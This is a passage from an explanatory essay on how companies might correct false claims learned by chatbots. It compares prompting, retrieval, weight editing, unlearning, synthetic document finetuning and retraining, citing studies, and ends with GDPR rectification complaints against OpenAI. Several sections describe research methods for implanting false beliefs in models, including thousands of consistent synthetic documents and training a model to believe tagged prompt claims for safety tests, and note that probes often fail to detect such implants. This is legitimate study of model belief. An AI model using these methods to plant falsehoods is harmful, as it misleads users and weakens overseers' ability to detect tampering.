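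Researchers could measure newspaper corrections much as Gracia measured corrigenda. Many newspapers publish lists of their corrections, and Common Crawl's archives contain many of the pages as they were before correction. A program could count how often each version appears in FineWeb, check whether the software that extracts a page's main text keeps the correction note, and ask models about the corrected facts with and without search.

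Such a study would miss errors that a newspaper removes without a notice. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI system at the American newspaper chain McClatchy introduced a mistake into an article, and that the chain deleted the line without publishing a correction, apparently against its own policy. Anyone who had copied the first version would have had no way of knowing that it had changed. The study would also miss false denials that a ministry never admits were false, because there would be no notice of those either.

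## Changing what a trained model believes

Suppose a company has released a chatbot whose model learned from forty news stories that no one was hurt in the factory explosion. An inquiry then reports that four people died. The company has six ways to correct the chatbot.

| Method | What the company does | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Adds "Four people died in the explosion" to the hidden text that comes with every question | No |
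| Retrieval | Has the software fetch the inquiry's report when someone asks | No |
| Weight editing | Calculates a small change that links the explosion to four deaths | Yes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to stop answering "no one was hurt" | Yes |
| Further training | Trains the model on many documents that mention the four deaths | Yes |
| Retraining | Removes the false claim from the corpus and trains a new model | Yes, from the start |

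One correct answer is weak evidence that any of these methods has changed what a model believes. A model might reply "four" when asked how many people died in the explosion, but still treat the explosion as harmless when asked to write a history of the factory.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how far a claim put into a model behaves like something it learned in ordinary training. One of their false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested such claims in three ways:

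- **Use in related tasks.** The model wrote code for a smart oven, answered questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.
- **Resistance to challenge.** The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
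- **Internal representation.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the values a model computes internally, to separate ordinary true statements from false ones. They then checked how it classified the implanted claim.

"Belief" here is shorthand for these results and doesn't imply that a model holds opinions as a person does.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The claims included events after the model's knowledge cutoff, earlier events, subtle technical errors, and contradictions of basic knowledge, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The researchers compared three ways of implanting each claim, which were a prompt, weight editing and synthetic document finetuning. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers, so the results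 don't show how often Llama hedged.

### Corrections in the prompt

An instruction in the prompt takes effect at once and requires almost no resources. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts and used the best one. The prompted model applied most of the claims widely, even in tasks that never mentioned them. But it often abandoned a claim when the researchers told it to reason from first principles or when a second model argued back.

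The prompt hadn't changed the model's weights, and under pressure the model went back to what it had learned. The company's model learned the ministry's denial, so a user who insists that no one was hurt might bring that denial back. But the challengers in the experiment were arguing for the truth. A true correction is harder to argue against and may hold up better, though the experiment didn't test one.

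A company can't put thousands of corrections in every prompt, but retrieval can add a corrected page only when it is relevant. In Gracia's test, most models picked the right version of a law when given both versions with labels. Retrieval fails when the chatbot doesn't search or finds only the old stories. It also doesn't help people who use the same model in a product without search.

Training can make a model accept statements in its prompt more fully. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to build a single model that would believe any claim placed between special tags. They wanted to use it in safety tests that require a model to be wrong about its situation. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the tagged claim before each document, and then tested the model on claims it had never seen.

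An answer counted towards the "belief rate" only if it agreed with the claim and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The researchers also translated the model's internal values into the words they were closest to producing. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the original model processed a false claim than a true one, but not in the trained model.

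The original model's 9% understates how often it followed the prompt, because when it followed a claim, it almost always added where the claim came from. A chatbot that replies "according to the inquiry, four people died" would fail this test, but it would serve a reader better than one that doesn't name its source. The trained model was weaker than one trained on a single claim when a user pushed back. It did worst on events after its knowledge cutoff, which are the ones a company would most often need to add. It would also accept a ministry's falsehood in the tags as readily as an inquiry's finding.

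### Withdrawing a reason without changing the answer

Some corrections remove evidence without giving a new answer. Suppose the ministry had correctly announced four deaths, a hospital had confirmed them, and the ministry then withdrew its statement because the date was wrong. The hospital's evidence still supports the figure, so the answer should stay the same.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026), another November study, found that models are bad at this. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. It was first told that B had priority, and it chose B. In the next message, it was told that B's priority had been withdrawn and was asked to choose again. B was still the right answer in the half of cases where it also had the highest score, but in the rest the right answer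 changed.

All ten open models answered the first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay. They seem to have treated the loss of one reason as a sign that the answer was wrong. Letting them reason briefly first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Two tests of formal logic showed a similar pattern, although the models were poor at those to begin with. In a fourth task, about keeping track of changes in a story, they did slightly better when the answer should stay.

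Telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised their accuracy on unchanged answers by an average of only about three percentage points across the four tasks. Finetuning on a task helped much more, but improved performance on other tasks only modestly. The withdrawals came as messages in a conversation, so a chatbot that finds a retraction notice on the web might behave differently.

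A model can also fail to correct itself when it has the right information. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) gave three small models questions, each followed by a wrong answer presented as the model's own, and let the models continue writing. One question asked for a politician born in New York City, and the answer given was Hillary Clinton. The study used only answers that the model could identify as wrong when asked separately. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question.

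A probe of the models' internal values showed that they usually represented their wrong answers as correct while writing them. When the researchers shifted those values towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of their answers. The study left out newer models that reason at length, which often do reconsider. But a chatbot that answers quickly is unlikely to correct itself after starting a reply with "No one was hurt", even if the correct fact is stored elsewhere in its weights.

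### Editing weights directly

Researchers use weight editing to try to change one fact without retraining the model. AlphaEdit, the method that Slocum and colleagues tested, treats part of the model as a lookup table in which the internal values for a subject, such as "France", retrieve the values for an object, such as "Paris". The method calculates a change to the weights so that "France" retrieves "Rome" instead, while disturbing other pairs as little as possible.

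AlphaEdit did badly on all three aspects of belief depth. An edit often changed one detail of a claim without connecting it to the rest of the story. This is partly because events don't fit the method's format. For example, one of the false claims was that a Kansas abortion amendment passed in 2022 by 52% to 48%. If the edit contains only "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", it doesn't identify the amendment. If it includes more detail, AlphaEdit tends to link the result to the surrounding words instead of to the vote. Giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each statement didn't consistently improve the results.

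AlphaEdit was designed for simple pairs of subject and object, so this was a hard test. But many official falsehoods are about events too. A claim like "no one was hurt in the explosion" resembles the claim about the Kansas vote more than one about the capital of France.

### Four deaths and three more questions

Even an edit that works may leave related answers wrong, which researchers call the ripple problem. Suppose the company edits the number of deaths from zero to four, and the chatbot now answers correctly when asked how many people died. A user then asks three more questions.

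1. **How many people died in factory accidents that year?** The ministry's total was 31, so the answer should now be 35. The model may still give 31, because it learned that number from other documents.
2. **What caused the explosion?** The ministry blamed lightning, but the inquiry found a faulty gas valve. Nothing in the number four would lead the model to the valve.
3. **Who was responsible?** The ministry's account had no one to blame. The inquiry blamed the factory's owner for ignoring two warnings about the valve, which the model can't work out from the death toll either.

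The model could work out the new total by combining the correction with what it already knew. The other two answers require additional facts, so the company would have to list everything the ministry's account got wrong.

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced RippleEdits to test whether editing one fact in a model also updates linked facts. It contains 5,000 edits, each with 10 to 15 questions about linked facts. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, methods that change a model's weights updated fewer than half of the linked facts, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a test on two models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. Even when an edit succeeded, the models scored only 33% and 50% on facts that followed logically from it, though the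 set of edits was very small.

Editing one fact in a model can also damage others. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes damage to other facts about the same subject, such as a person's job after an edit to their birthplace, from damage to apparently unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. Correcting what a chatbot says about one explosion could therefore alter what it says about another. Most tests would miss this because they cover only facts with an obvious link to the edit. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) checks a broader range of facts for ones the model got right before the update and wrong after it.

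### Unlearning a claim

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses certain content. Developers have mostly tried it on private data, copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) tested it on individual claims from research papers, including 141 claims from 91 papers that journals had since retracted.

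They had a model write questions about each claim in several formats, such as multiple choice and true or false, and split the questions into two sets. They trained on one set and tested on both. If the model had lost the claim itself, it should do badly on both sets, but if it had only learned to avoid certain wordings, it should still do well on the set it wasn't trained on.

The basic method lowers

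L = E_forget[log p(a | q)] − λ · E_keep[log p(a | q)]

where p(a | q) is the probability that the model gives to answer a after question q, and E is an average over a set of questions. Lowering L makes the answers in the first set less likely and the answers in the second more likely, with λ setting the balance. The questions to keep covered earlier work that the papers cited and other details from the same papers. The researchers also tried a gentler method, called negative preference optimisation (NPO), which pushes less hard once an answer has become unlikely.

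The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the retracted papers in two of their tests.

| Model | Questions used in unlearning | Other questions on the same claims | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, before | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| After the basic method | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, before | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| After NPO with questions to keep | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

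Olmo still got most of the other questions right, so it had not lost the claims. Llama did badly on both sets, but it also lost almost 14 points on a test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%. The 12.8% score may not reflect forgetting either. Someone who knew nothing would get about half of any true-or-false questions right, so a score that low suggests Llama had partly learned to avoid the right answers.

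Paul and colleagues tested only two small models and left out methods that work on a model's internal values, so larger models and other methods might do better. A more basic objection, for official falsehoods, is that unlearning removes an answer without giving the model a better one. A chatbot that had unlearned "no one was hurt" would still have no information about the four deaths, and it might invent a number.

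### Further training on documents

Synthetic document finetuning gives the model something to learn in place of the old claim. Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world where a false claim was true, including the claim's background and consequences. A model then wrote 40,000 documents consistent with the description, such as news reports, textbook chapters and research papers. This deals with much of the ripple problem, because the documents can cover the total, the cause and the people responsible along with the death toll. The documents averaged about 500 tokens each and cost roughly $80 per claim to write. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the result.

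The model usually used the claims in related tasks, and it mostly kept asserting them when the researchers warned it that it had been trained on false information. In debates, it often tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the invented documents. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference. The ordinary probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

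Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the main exception. After learning the false law of gravity, the model used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text. The researchers also trained a stricter probe, on a smaller Llama model, to detect any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. False claims about events, which include many official falsehoods, can therefore be very hard to distinguish from real knowledge, even by examining the model's internals.

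These results suggest that many consistent documents can implant a falsehood in a model, and that the same method might install a correction, though the researchers did not test the latter.

The effect typically appeared at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety mattered more than realism. A model trained on 40,000 rewordings of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on more varied texts, but it was much less likely to use the claim elsewhere. By analogy, a press release that newspapers reprint word for word may change only a model's direct answers, while a falsehood that also appears in editorials, schoolbooks and speeches could affect its reasoning. Coverage of Iraq's weapons in 2002 had this variety. These findings may not apply to pretraining, where any one claim is a tiny part of the text.

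The best reason to expect the method to work for corrections is that it overrode what the model had already learned about real events. One false claim was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf, a Saudi-funded tour, in 2022, when in fact he joined it. A correction such as "Four people died in the explosion" is at least as plausible as that claim, and the training objective is the same whether the replacement is true or false. The researchers also trained a model on documents about 20 true claims, but to check their probes rather than to replace false beliefs.

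A direct test would start with an error that models already make. In Gracia's study, all five models described a required test for food-contact plastics as optional. Researchers could write documents that apply the current rule, train one of those models on them, and measure all three aspects of belief depth. They could also try Penman's Goggles method, which corrects the training update instead of the text, on the same error.

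The method also has side effects. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false account of how an ALS drug won approval, and without precautions the model brought up the drug when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and marking the synthetic documents with a prefix reduced this but didn't eliminate it. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on a single false claim also became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. Documents that describe real events might do less damage. But nobody has shown what happens to a model after the thousands of separate corrections a company would need to make to address official falsehoods seriously.

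### Retraining from a cleaned corpus

If the company removes the false claim from its corpus and trains a new model, there is no old belief to overwrite. This is the most thorough method in principle and by far the slowest. A full training run takes weeks and costs millions of dollars even for a model like Olmo 3, so no company would do one just to correct a claim about one explosion. The company could instead save its corrections for the next model and rely on retrieval until then.

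In the closest test, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from a corpus and pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models lacked the knowledge, did no worse on unrelated tests, and resisted attempts to restore it with up to 300 million tokens of further training. This is much stronger evidence that the knowledge was absent than the unlearning results give. But the models could still use the information when it appeared in a prompt, so a retrained chatbot could still repeat the ministry's denial after finding it in a search.

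A specialised technical subject is also easier to remove from training data than a claim that forty newspapers reported in different words. The company would have to find most of those stories and still keep the inquiry's report. No published study appears to have removed a particular official falsehood from the training data, retrained the model, and measured what the new model believed.

### The right to rectification

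The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Under Article 16, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, people can demand "the rectification of inaccurate personal data" about themselves without undue delay.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, in April 2024, was on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block the date in answers to prompts with his name only by blocking everything else about him too.

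A month later, a task force of EU privacy regulators concluded that OpenAI's measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) reported. This was an opinion, not an order. The Austrian regulator passed Schrems's complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The complaint was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

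The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned ChatGPT's false claim that a man had murdered two of his children. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the statement and finetune the model to stop it producing such results. The Irish regulator now also has this case, which was still pending in November 2026.

Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over its legal basis for using personal data, a data breach, transparency and age checks. According to PPC Land, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because authority over OpenAI had moved to Ireland before Italy decided. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law. At the time, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It is therefore still unsettled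 whether a company must change the model or may just filter its answers. Meyerdierks and Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* raises the prior question of whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data.

No comparable right covers false statements about events. If the ministry had wrongly named a living worker as the cause of the explosion, and a chatbot repeated it, that worker could demand a correction under the GDPR. But "No one was hurt" names nobody, so no one could demand a correction on that basis. The families of the four people who died couldn't use the GDPR on the victims' behalf either, because it doesn't apply to data about the dead.
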